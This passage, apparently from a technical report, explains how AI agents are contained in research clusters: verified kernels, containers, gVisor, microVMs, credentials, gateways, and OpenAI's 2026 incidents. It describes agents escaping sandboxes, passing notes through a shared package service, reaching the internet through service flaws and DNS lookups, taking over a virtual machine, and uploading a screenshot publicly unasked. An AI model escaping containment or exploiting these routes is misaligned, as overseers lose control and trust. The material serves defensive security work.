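Many AI clusters use x86 servers, where seL4's only completed proof is that the code follows its specification. That proof doesn't cover the processor's support for virtual machines. seL4's multicore version is also unverified, and developers have found defects in it. A laboratory could therefore install seL4 on an ordinary server and have neither the integrity nor the secrecy theorem. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't give you a verified kernel, and that building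 on one doesn't by itself give you an isolated system.

### The HACMS attacks

The US defense research agency DARPA tested seL4 against a red team of professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. The team first attacked a quadcopter running conventional software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, they got in through its video camera, replaced the encryption keys protecting its radio link, and flew the quadcopter back to their own base.

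HACMS researchers then rebuilt the software for the quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, they divided the mission computer into two seL4 partitions. One contained the critical software, including the links to the flight controls and the ground station. The other ran the camera software on Linux, where the red team installed its own code. The red team therefore started inside the system, much as an agent starts inside a sandbox, and had to break out of its partition.

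In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission in Arizona while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus planted with a USB stick during maintenance. The attacks took over some subsystems but didn't affect the flight's safety. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the safety pilot never touched the controls. Attackers at the hacking conference DEF CON later failed to break into the quadcopter.

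These tests are useful because they could have exposed a false assumption, which the proof alone could not do. But a failed attack proves little, as Anderson had said of the tiger teams. Cofer (2018) explains that the researchers also used safer programming languages and generated the final system from a verified model of its architecture, so the result can't be credited to the kernel alone. A helicopter's computer has a fixed job and a few known connections, so its designers could write a much stricter policy than they could for an agent with an open-ended task.

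### Verified hypervisors

A *hypervisor* runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own operating system. Most hypervisors are too large to verify in full, so researchers have tried moving the code that matters most into a small core and verifying only that.

SeKVM, developed at Columbia University, is a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Its core controls access to each virtual machine's memory and registers. The rest of KVM and Linux still handles devices and scheduling, but the core doesn't rely on it for security. In 2021 the researchers published a machine-checked proof that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine's data, even if an attacker takes over the rest. Unlike seL4's proofs, this one covers multicore computers. The proof doesn't guarantee that a virtual machine keeps running, and virtual machines must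 encrypt their own network and disk traffic, because the code outside the core handles it.

SeKVM's theorem is more useful for protecting a virtual machine than for containing one. If an agent breaks out of its virtual machine and takes over the untrusted Linux system, the theorem still holds, and the agent can't read the other virtual machines' memory. But the agent now controls the host's network connection and any credentials stored on the host. To contain the agent, a laboratory would have to protect the connection and credentials some other way.

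Amazon announced a similar component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, in December 2025 along with its Graviton5 processor. It is a small part of the hypervisor in Amazon's cloud, and Amazon says it has formally verified that the component isolates customers' virtual machines from one another and from Amazon's staff. That claim doesn't cover a customer's network rules or passwords. If a customer gives a virtual machine a password for the release pipeline, software on that machine can use it however well the hypervisor isolates the machine.

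| System | Component with the proof | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel's C code, and on some processors the compiled program | The code follows its specification; on some processors, also integrity and secrecy between domains |
| SeKVM | The small core inside KVM | Confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | One part of Amazon's hypervisor | Isolation of virtual machines from one another and from Amazon's staff |

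### A verified kernel in the example cluster

Suppose the engineers rebuild one machine in the cluster on a fully verified configuration of seL4, with separate partitions for each run, the package mirror and the log collector. If the assumptions hold and the engineers have set the permissions correctly, no code that an agent writes can change another run's memory, read it directly or take over the kernel. This guarantee is much stronger than a record of no escapes so far, because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

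However, the guarantee covers a single machine, not the whole cluster. Once data leaves through a network card, its safety depends on the network equipment and the software at the other end. If a laboratory runs its agents in ordinary microVMs on x86 servers, none of these theorems apply.

The kernel's proof can't show that the mirror uses its connections safely, just as it can't for the router manager in the integrity paper. If an agent gets the mirror to contact a forbidden address, the kernel allows it because a permitted program is using a permitted connection. A verified kernel underneath the proxy that failed in OpenAI's July incident would not have helped.

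An agent can also do harm without exploiting any flaw. Suppose the operators ask it to free up disk space and let it delete files in a shared results folder, and it deletes the only copy of another team's results. The kernel allows each deletion because the agent has permission. The integrity theorem still holds, because the agent changed only what the policy allowed. Preventing the loss would have required narrower permissions or a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

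## How do research sandboxes separate model-written code from its host?

Even without a proof like seL4's, a laboratory can limit how much of an ordinary Linux server's software an agent's code can reach, and therefore which flaws the code can exploit. Containers, gVisor and microVMs all do this, and differ mainly in which kernel handles the code's system calls.

Suppose an agent in the example cluster writes a Python program that adds a line to a file called results.txt. To open the file, the program makes a system call. How that call is handled depends on the design of the sandbox and on how much of the work is left to the *host*, the server it runs on.

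### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary programs that run on the host's kernel under extra restrictions. *Namespaces* control what the programs can see by giving them their own lists of files, processes and network connections. *Control groups* cap the processor time and memory the programs can use. A *system-call filter* blocks some of the few hundred calls that Linux offers.

When the Python program tries to open results.txt, the processor switches directly into the host's kernel, which handles these calls for every container on the server. The kernel applies the filter, which has to allow this call because almost every program opens files. It then looks up the name in the container's own view of the file system, finds the matching file on the host's disk, checks the permissions and returns a handle.

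The trusted computing base therefore includes the host's kernel. A server uses only part of Linux's tens of millions of lines of source code, but that part is still far larger than seL4. One bug in how the kernel handles a permitted system call could give an agent control of the host and every other container on it.

The trusted computing base also includes the container runtime, the program that sets up the restrictions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a 2024 flaw, since patched, in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes use. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. Isolation failed at the runtime, which was wrongly assumed to give a new container nothing from the host beyond what the operators had chosen.

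Operators often run a container's programs as an ordinary user rather than as "root", the administrator account. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for its evaluation software, warns against relying on this, because a capable model may become root inside its container.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges, and it has its own version of most Linux system calls.

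When the Python program tries to open results.txt, gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can carry it out. gVisor's Sentry looks up the name in its own records, checks the permissions and returns a handle that works only inside the sandbox. If the file's contents are on the host's disk, the Sentry makes its own, more limited request to the host's kernel. A filter restricts the Sentry to a short list of host system calls.

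An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry may take it over, along with any files and connections the operators gave that sandbox. Taking over the host as well normally requires a second bug, in the part of the host's kernel that handles the Sentry's requests. A kernel bug there could be enough by itself if the program can trigger it through a Sentry that is working properly. The host's kernel therefore stays in the trusted computing base, but the program can reach much less of it.

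gVisor can look less secure than a container from the inside. Some controls that a container locks appear to be open in gVisor, according to *Isolation Levels*, a documentation page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. gVisor only imitates these controls, so changing them does not affect the host. METR tells people who score escape tests to judge whether the agent reached the host, not whether it found something that looked dangerous. Similarly, Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran one agent as root and explained that this did not give it root power over the host.

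### MicroVMs

A microVM gives each sandbox its own Linux kernel, the *guest kernel*. The processor runs the guest in a special mode that keeps it out of the host's memory. Amazon's Firecracker is a small program that creates microVMs with Linux's KVM hypervisor.

The Python program's call goes to the guest kernel, which finds results.txt, checks the permissions and returns a handle. The host is normally involved only when the guest kernel reads or writes its disk, because that disk is a file on the host. To save the new line, the guest kernel puts a request in memory it shares with Firecracker. The processor then leaves guest mode, and KVM notifies Firecracker, which writes the data to the disk file. The request contains only a position on the disk and the data to put there, so the host has no file names or permissions to interpret.

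Firecracker offers the guest only a few simple virtual devices, which keeps the code that reads the guest's requests small. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, gives this as one reason for choosing Firecracker. Another is that the host can give a microVM only the communication channels it chooses. Docker is best known for containers, but it runs each coding agent in a microVM, according to its *Isolation layers*.

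A bug in the guest kernel gives an agent control of only its own microVM. A bug in Firecracker's device code could give it control of the Firecracker process, which normally runs with few privileges and its own system-call filter. But a single bug in KVM or in the processor's virtualization could give it control of the host. The proof for SeKVM doesn't remove this risk, because Firecracker normally uses the standard, unverified KVM.

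| Design | What answers the program's system calls | What the separation depends on | Single flaw that could expose the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel and the container runtime | A bug in any permitted system call |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The interception of calls, and the host kernel's handling of the Sentry's requests | A host-kernel bug that code can trigger through the Sentry |
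| MicroVM | The guest kernel | The processor's virtualization, KVM, and the host kernel's handling of Firecracker's requests | A bug in KVM or the processor |

The table supports ranking microVMs above gVisor and gVisor above containers, but this ranking comes from reasoning about what code can reach, and hardly anyone has tested it. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

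Graphics processors (GPUs) complicate the choice of sandbox. In METR's system, none of the stronger sandboxes can use one, so a task that needs a GPU runs in an ordinary container. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR recommends compensating with measures such as blocking internet access, requiring human approval or using a dedicated machine. Perot and Chen ran a model on GPUs inside gVisor, but a program in such a sandbox still sends commands to the host's GPU driver, so the driver becomes part of the trusted computing base. The agents in the example cluster avoid the problem because the model runs on separate serving machines, but experimental training code usually can't avoid it.

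### What the stronger designs cost

Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker could start a microVM in about 125 milliseconds and needed less than 5 megabytes of memory for each one, not counting the guest's own memory. For the thousand runs in the example cluster, that extra memory would total about 5 gigabytes.

The guest's own memory adds much more overhead. On METR's microVMs from Amazon, each sandbox gets a fixed amount of memory and can't exceed it, even briefly. By default, METR gives each sandbox 2 gibibytes and half a processor. A thousand such sandboxes would reserve about 2 terabytes of memory and 500 processors, whether or not the agents used them.

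A start time of 125 milliseconds matters a great deal for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for a single Python call that takes 50 milliseconds, and presents a tool meant to start in under 10 milliseconds. The tool is fast because it confines the program with features of the host's kernel, so it has the same main weakness as a container. Start time matters less for an agent that works in one sandbox for an hour, because the sandbox starts only once.

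gVisor has a different cost, because it adds work to each system call. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of running agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20 to 40 percent to reading files in sequence. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from the model, so the delay in connecting added at most 1 percent to that wait. An agent that compiles large programs would notice the slower files much more.

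*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured how much neighboring sandboxes slow each other down. A memory-intensive program ran for 80 minutes, and a competing sandbox was added every ten minutes, up to seven. gVisor was slower from the start because it translates memory addresses twice, and both it and ordinary containers slowed down as neighbors were added. Firecracker was slow at first, while it claimed memory from the host, but later neighbors didn't affect it. A crowded server could therefore skew test results by making an agent run out of time on a task it would otherwise have finished.

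Monitoring causes some of the slowdown that people blame on microVMs. METR found that a script in one of its microVMs could start only about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 in another setting that used the same kind of microVM. The slower setting recorded each program before letting it start.

Some programs don't work in a stronger sandbox. On METR's Amazon microVMs, 32-bit programs fail by default, and so do browsers that try to create their own sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of what an agent could do, which measured convenience rather than security. SideKernel's own sandbox and one other passed 19 tests, and the remaining three passed 12.

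Isolation also hides what the agent is doing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Corporate customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The boundary that contained the agent also blocked that software. Anthropic responded by letting administrators collect logs afterward, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

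### gVisor at Tencent

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of sandboxes. A model attempts a programming task, a sandbox runs the project's tests on its code, and training rewards the attempts that pass. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for this purpose. The figure is self-reported, since the three are Tencent engineers describing a system they built, in an article on gVisor's website.

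They chose gVisor over microVMs mainly for cost. They say microVMs have to run directly on physical servers, while gVisor also works inside ordinary virtual machines. Running gVisor inside a virtual machine also helps security, because code that escaped from gVisor would land in the virtual machine rather than on the physical server, although it could still reach the other sandboxes there.

The engineers worried mainly that gVisor would handle some system calls differently from Linux, which could make correct code fail its tests. Training would then penalize the model for a good answer. To check for this, they ran 74,379 test cases both in ordinary containers and in gVisor. The table shows the total and four of the ten task sets.

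| Tasks | Cases | Passed in ordinary containers | Passed in gVisor before fixes | Passed in gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

About 13 percent of the cases failed even in ordinary containers, often because the tests were unreliable. One test failed about a third of the time on any system, depending on the order in which the tests ran. Without the comparison to ordinary containers, the engineers could have blamed gVisor for these failures. The very low scores on Multi-SWE-RL came largely from Tencent's unfinished test setup.

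Many of the real differences came from single gaps in gVisor's version of Linux. For example, it lacked a system call for copying part of one file into another, so programs that used the call got an error. A bug also made a common terminal program use 96.6 percent of a processor core while idle. Fixing a few such problems repaired hundreds of cases, and gVisor has adopted more than ten of Tencent's fixes.

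gVisor still scored lower on some sets of tasks and higher on others, and these differences partly cancel out in the matching totals. The figures also don't measure how well gVisor resists attack. Tencent used AI agents to diagnose the failures, and engineers reviewed the proposed changes. That review matters for security because any change to the Sentry becomes part of the boundary.

Other laboratories may soon find gVisor easier to adopt. IT Brief UK reports that Ray, software that several reinforcement-learning systems use to coordinate their work, now includes gVisor sandboxing.

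### Inspect and its three axes

Evaluators run fewer sandboxes than Tencent but more varied tests. In August 2025 AISI released sandboxing tools for Inspect, its open-source software for evaluating models. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three options: Docker containers on one machine, groups of containers on a cluster (Kubernetes), and full virtual machines (Proxmox) for high-risk tests. AISI helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the tools.

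Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and collects the output, so the agent's code never needs the credentials that Inspect uses to call the model. But Inspect, like the cluster's log collector, has to read that output, and AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use it to attack Inspect.

The separation is incomplete because a tool's own code runs outside the sandbox, alongside Inspect. Only the work that the tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs inside it. A web search tool can therefore reach the internet even if the sandbox has no network connection.

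AISI classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- **Host** isolation keeps the model from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox or damaging it.
- **Network** isolation controls which other systems it can contact.

Two evaluations adapted from examples in AISI's documentation show how the axes work together. In one, the model must report whether a certain file is in the current directory, and its only tool lists files. In the other, an agent with a command line tries to break into a "victim" machine that the testers set up.

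| Axis | Finding a file | Breaking into a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Strict: the model can only list files | Loose: the agent can run any program |
| Host | An ordinary container | A virtual machine |
| Network | No connections | The victim machine only |

An ordinary container is enough for the file question because the model can't run its own code. The break-in test needs broad tools to measure the agent's skill, so the host and network limits have to be stronger.

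Small changes can undo these choices. If an evaluator doesn't supply a Docker configuration file, Inspect writes one that turns the network off. A file supplied by the evaluator, perhaps only to set a memory limit, replaces Inspect's version completely, and Docker allows internet connections by default. The file question could accidentally gain internet access this way. METR's strictest level guards against such mistakes by ignoring or refusing a task's own requests for network access, and by refusing to start if any of its controls is missing.

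Perot and Chen's demonstration isolated the host but allowed internet access. An agent inside gVisor took a screenshot of a website but could not display it in the chat, so it uploaded the screenshot to a public image-hosting service without being asked and replied with the link.

### Escape tests and microVMs

AISI has also tested host isolation directly. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that frontier models could find and exploit known kinds of weakness that the researchers had planted in containers.

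This is good evidence that a laboratory can't expect a configuration mistake to go unnoticed. It is much weaker evidence about a correctly configured, up-to-date container, because the models didn't have to discover a new flaw. The researchers relied on an outer sandbox with no known flaws to keep the test safe.

An agent that exploits a Linux kernel bug from inside a container can take over the host. From inside a microVM, the same exploit gives it control of only the guest kernel, and it would still need a flaw in KVM, the processor or the software between the guest and the host. The benchmark provides no evidence about whether current models can find such a flaw.

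Configuration mistakes matter just as much in a microVM. If operators share a host folder and let the guest write to it, an agent can change the host's files without escaping the microVM. Inspect blocks such folders for Docker by default because an agent could use one to change the settings of later runs. A correctly configured sandbox also needs security updates, which Inspect doesn't check for.

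Anthropic runs code from its Claude chat service in gVisor and reports that gVisor, the system-call filters and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable. However, a proxy that Anthropic wrote itself to control which internet services an agent could contact failed. This suggests that a laboratory with a strong host boundary should look for problems in its custom network controls.

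## How is research code kept from credentials, networks and release systems?

Even a sandbox that perfectly separates an agent's code from its host can fail to contain the agent. If every run in the example cluster can read a credential for the release pipeline, an agent can publish software to customers without attacking the host. It doesn't need to read the credential if a service that holds one will act on the agent's requests. Engineers therefore have to trace what each run can do through the services it can reach, as well as what it can do to the host.

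### The authority graph

One way to trace this is to draw the cluster as a graph. Each run, service and store is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A can read what B holds or send it something that it will process. The example cluster has these arrows:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Each run | Package mirror, log collector, serving machines |
| Package mirror | Internet, every run |
| Serving machines | Weight store, every run |

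The mirror has arrows to the runs because the runs install packages from it. The serving machines have arrows to the runs because the model's replies become the agents' commands. No arrow leads to the release pipeline. Suppose also that all thousand runs share one credential for the mirror, which lets them upload files as well as download packages.

One run can reach the points its own arrows lead to, the points those lead to, and so on until nothing new appears. Its own arrows lead to the mirror, the log collector and the serving machines. Those lead to the internet, the weight store and the other 999 runs, which lead to nothing new. One run can therefore reach 1,004 of the 1,005 other points, all except the release pipeline.

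That count assumes an agent can take over any service it can send a request to. If the services have no exploitable flaws, the mirror only fetches packages and the serving machines only return text, so the agent can't read the weights or use the internet freely. It can still reach the other 999 runs, because the shared credential lets it leave a file in the mirror for them to read. OpenAI found that its agents had used a shared credential this way in May 2026, without exploiting any vulnerability.

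Now suppose the operators give each run its own download-only credential, fill the mirror in advance, and remove the mirror's link to the internet.

| What one run can reach | Before, if services have no flaws | Before, if it can take over services | After, if services have no flaws | After, if it can take over services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 999 runs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Internet | Package requests only | Yes | No | No |
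| Weight store | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Release pipeline | No | No | No | No |

A laboratory needs both to issue the new credentials and to remove the mirror's outside connection, because the credentials only close a route that required no flaw, and a flaw could still open a route through the connection. On July 5 and 6, 2026, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the flaw it knew about. But its mirror could still connect to the outside, and within days agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

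In the last column's setup, an agent that takes over the serving machines can still read the weights, but it can't send them outside. It can also reach the other runs, because all the runs share the mirror and the serving machines. The operators could split the cluster into ten groups of 100 runs and give each group its own mirror and serving machines. One run could then reach at most 99 others.

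Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's agents didn't need a live package service. He would have them ask human operators or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. A read-only disk is safer than a mirror because it has no software to take over. But if each of the thousand runs asked for one missing package and a person spent two minutes on each request, the work would take about 33 hours. An agent would answer the requests faster, but it would add a new service that every run could send messages to.

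The graph also misses routes if its list of arrows is incomplete. If the release pipeline installs packages from the same mirror, the mirror has an arrow to the pipeline, and one run can reach all 1,005 points. An engineer's laptop belongs on the graph too if it holds pipeline credentials, because a malicious file in a run's results might take over the laptop when the engineer opens it and use them. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a column by a security researcher, mentions seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. In those cases, the boundary failed in trusted software outside the sandbox, which interacted with the restricted agent in ways its designers hadn't intended.

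### Credentials for one task

A credential limited to one task typically works as follows.

1. When a run starts, a credential service outside the sandbox issues it a token. The token names the run, the service it may use, the permitted operations and an expiry time, and the credential service signs it so that nobody can alter it.
2. The run presents the token with each request to the mirror.
3. The mirror checks the signature, then checks that the token names this mirror and this operation and hasn't expired.
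4. When the run ends, the credential service cancels the token, even if it had time left.

A short token lifetime helps mainly after the run. During the run, an agent can use a token within seconds of finding it, so the operations the token permits matter more. A token that only allows downloads from the mirror is nearly useless to an agent that wants to upload something.

Separate tokens also make it easier to respond to an incident, because the operators can see which run made a request and cut off only that run. If all thousand runs share one credential, the mirror's records show the same name for every request, and canceling the credential stops every run.

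OpenAI applied this idea to its staff before applying it to its agents. Maginative reported in 2024 that an internal tool called AccessManager gave the company's researchers and developers limited, temporary access. Two years later, many of the company's research runs still shared one credential for the package service. A laboratory that carefully limits its employees' access should check that it limits the access of the programs they start just as carefully.

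A safer design keeps important credentials out of the sandbox, as Inspect does with the ones it uses to call the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) describes a toolkit that similarly keeps credentials in the *harness*, the program that runs the agent and calls its tools. If the agent needs a database record, it sends the request to the harness, which queries the database and returns the result.

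An agent can't copy a credential it never sees, but it can still ask the harness to misuse one. The harness then risks becoming a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file, so it should check each request against what the task allows. The SC Media column argues that this check has to happen outside the model, because an agent isn't permitted to take an action just because it believes the action would help with its task.

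Fake credentials can serve as traps. Operators might leave a fake password where no task requires an agent to look, then raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. The National Law Review lists such "canaries" among the practices that the three US agencies recommend, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

### Machines that last for one run

A single-use machine starts from a known copy of its software, runs one task and is then discarded. If an agent installs a hidden program or changes a setting, the change doesn't carry over to the next run. The US agencies recommend these machines and also ask laboratories to find and restrict other ways an agent's activity could outlast its run, particularly copying the model's weights and running the model where nobody monitors it.

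Deleting a machine doesn't delete what its agent left elsewhere. In May, OpenAI's agents found notes that agents in other runs had left in the package service. To prevent this, the operators would have had to clear the shared service as well, or stop runs from writing to it.

Saved progress causes a similar problem. OpenAI's toolkit can save a *snapshot* of an agent's work and restore it in a new container if the old one fails, which is useful for tasks that take many hours. But if the agent had planted something harmful among the saved files, restoring the snapshot would bring it back. After a suspected incident, operators should restore only the data they need and take the software from a clean copy.

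### Outbound traffic

A run that needs outside access should go through a *gateway*, a separate machine that makes connections on its behalf. The run's network has no other route outside. The gateway checks each requested destination against an *allowlist* of approved destinations. If the destination is listed, the gateway opens its own connection, passes the data along and records what it sent. Otherwise, it blocks the request. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker, because someone would have to think of every harmful one in advance.

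An allowlist restricts where traffic goes but not what it does there. If the list includes a code-sharing website for downloads, an agent that finds somebody's password can also publish there. The gateway can block uploads, but some websites change their data in response to an ordinary page request. Destinations that the operators control are therefore safer than public websites, even well-known ones.

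Name lookups can carry information out of a cluster, which is easy to overlook. Before contacting a website, a program usually looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. If the cluster's own DNS server doesn't have the address, it may forward the query, and the information in it, to a server outside. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI's DNS filter failed to contain a model in training because the company had wrongly assumed that its settings kept lookups from reaching unapproved servers. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI has since limited lookups to approved domains and record types.

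The run must also be unable to change these rules. Software inside the sandbox can't guarantee this, because an agent that becomes administrator there could turn that software off. The rules belong on equipment outside the host, under an account that no run or service uses. In July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked its connection, but the agent got out through the package service, which was allowed to connect to the outside.

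Cloud computing makes isolation harder because anyone with the right credential can create a new machine or network link with a single command. An agent with such a credential could create a path that bypasses the existing rules without changing them. OpenAI now has controls intended to stop runs and compromised services from creating outbound paths.

### OpenAI's architecture after July 2026

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then assessed the remaining kinds of work one by one. The company says the new standards have been costly and have delayed its research.

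The new design assumes that an attacker may take over any single run, service or machine, perhaps through an unknown flaw. Risky or untrusted code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Separate network rules apply at the sandbox and across the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that runs can still reach, so that none offers an easier way out.

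If an agent in this system tries to contact an outside address, the sandbox's network rules block the connection. If the agent has escaped its virtual machine and disabled those rules, the cluster's rules should still block it, because OpenAI enforces them separately. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the company added blocks at two independent layers after the September incident, and that either would have been enough to prevent it. This protection depends on the layers being separate. If one administrator's credential could change both, an agent that obtained it could disable both.

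OpenAI tightened its rules on internet access between August and October. Under the August plan, high-risk work could use only a service with stored web pages, while other research could get live pages if OpenAI approved the case. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, announced an "offline world" for its models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has removed live internet access for all frontier models during training.

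The offline world is a stored, searchable copy of part of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers, coding environments and other computer tools but can't reach live websites. They can communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorized. The company says training and most evaluation don't need the live internet.

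A stored copy of web pages, like a package mirror filled in advance, can be used without sending outside requests that could carry hidden information. But some tasks may be impossible if the copy lacks a page they need. In May, OpenAI's agents began probing the package service when their tasks referred to files they couldn't get, so task writers need to check that the offline environment contains what each task requires.

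Business Standard reports that OpenAI kept some of the cluster's connections for metrics such as training speed, logs of what programs do, and authentication, which checks the identity of people and machines. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

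Each of these links is another arrow out of the cluster on the authority graph. AI agents testing for OpenAI found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. The company responded with software patches and tighter network restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes network perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. But in the October account, some links remained, and their safety depended on the software at each end.

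Network rules also can't separate harmless from harmful traffic on a permitted link, so OpenAI has expanded its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it generates. The classifiers pass anything worrying to more powerful automated reviewers.

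Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI itself. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators haven't verified all of the fixes.

### From research to production

Research has to produce something that people can use, so the route from the cluster to the release pipeline can't stay closed forever. Suppose an agent writes a correction to the software that serves customers. A laboratory could handle it like this:

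1. The agent submits the correction as source code. Its run has no credential for the production system, so a separate service copies the text into a queue.
2. An engineer reviews the change, including any new packages it would install.
3. A single-use machine outside the research cluster builds the program from the reviewed code. It also calculates the program's *hash*, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.
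4. A second machine, managed by different people, repeats the build. If the build is *reproducible*, both machines produce the same file and therefore the same hash.
5. A signing service records the source code, packages, machines and reviewers involved. This record is the program's *provenance*. The service signs it together with the hash.
6. Two people approve the release. The pipeline checks the signature and both approvals, and refuses anything that lacks them.

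These steps catch different problems. The signature shows whether someone swapped the file after the build, while the second build can show that someone tampered with the first build machine. Requiring two approvals means that one careless employee or one stolen account can't release software alone. None of these steps helps if the reviewers misunderstand a malicious change, because the machines would build, sign and release what the reviewers approved. If both build machines use the same compiler, the second build also misses a trap door in that compiler.

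The gateway's allowlist and the cluster's network rules should go through a similar process, because they are usually files in which a one-line change can undo the protections of a much larger security system.

A trained model is harder to check because reviewers can't read its weights as they would source code, and a second training run would be very expensive. The second run might also produce different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them, and AI processors may add them in a different order each time. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can build up over a long training run.

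A signature on a model therefore shows that the file came from a particular training run, but not that the model is safe. Provenance still helps investigators find every model trained with a faulty piece of code or data. According to TechInformed, guidance on AI supply chains from the NSA and allied agencies directs readers to CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials, a standard format for listing what went into a model.

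Laboratories have to rely on tests of the model's behavior for the rest. OpenAI divides the process into research, internal deployment, where employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company now also uses *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The move to internal deployment deserves particular care because employees may give the model access to real code and documents long before any customer sees it.

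### What the government agencies recommend

The US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on October 16, 2026. According to the National Law Review, it contains ten voluntary practices, aimed mainly at organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, is narrower. It covers tests of AI for cyber security work, especially when the AI can run code or has reduced safeguards, and excludes production systems.

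| Control | US agencies | Australian key actions | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Least privilege, and canceling any credential an agent accessed | Limited permissions and short-lived credentials | No shared credential in new research runs |
| Machines | Single-use | Not specified | Compulsory virtual machines for risky code |
| Network | Strict allowlists and a monitored gateway | Study how agents could misuse network access | Two layers of rules, and no live internet for frontier training |
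| Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents | Test emergency shutdown procedures | New tools to stop tests by type of task or agent |

The Australian advice to test shutdown procedures addresses a weakness seen in OpenAI's September incident. The monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown that the company expected didn't happen. A person stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

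The US practices are more detailed about what to do before work resumes. Operators should rebuild the model, harness and other software from verified copies, then check that the allowlists, permissions, monitors and shutdown controls work. The agencies also suggest replaying the agent's actions from the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught them. This test is useful because it uses a real failure, but a laboratory that tested only past failures would miss new ones. Fixing a single flaw may also achieve little. OpenAI closed one in its package service in early July, and agents used another days later.

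The agencies also want laboratories to protect the monitors. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own logs, and operators should assume that an agent's output might contain an attack on the software that reads it.

AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* on October 1, before the other two documents. AISI runs dangerous tests itself, and it describes the document as an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remains. Its position is harder than OpenAI's in one respect, because AISI's tests needed the live internet to imitate a real attacker, while OpenAI can train most models on stored web pages. On October 12, AISI also published its view of the technical practices that AI companies most urgently need, which it plans to develop with industry and others.

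## What do hardware enclaves protect, and from whom?

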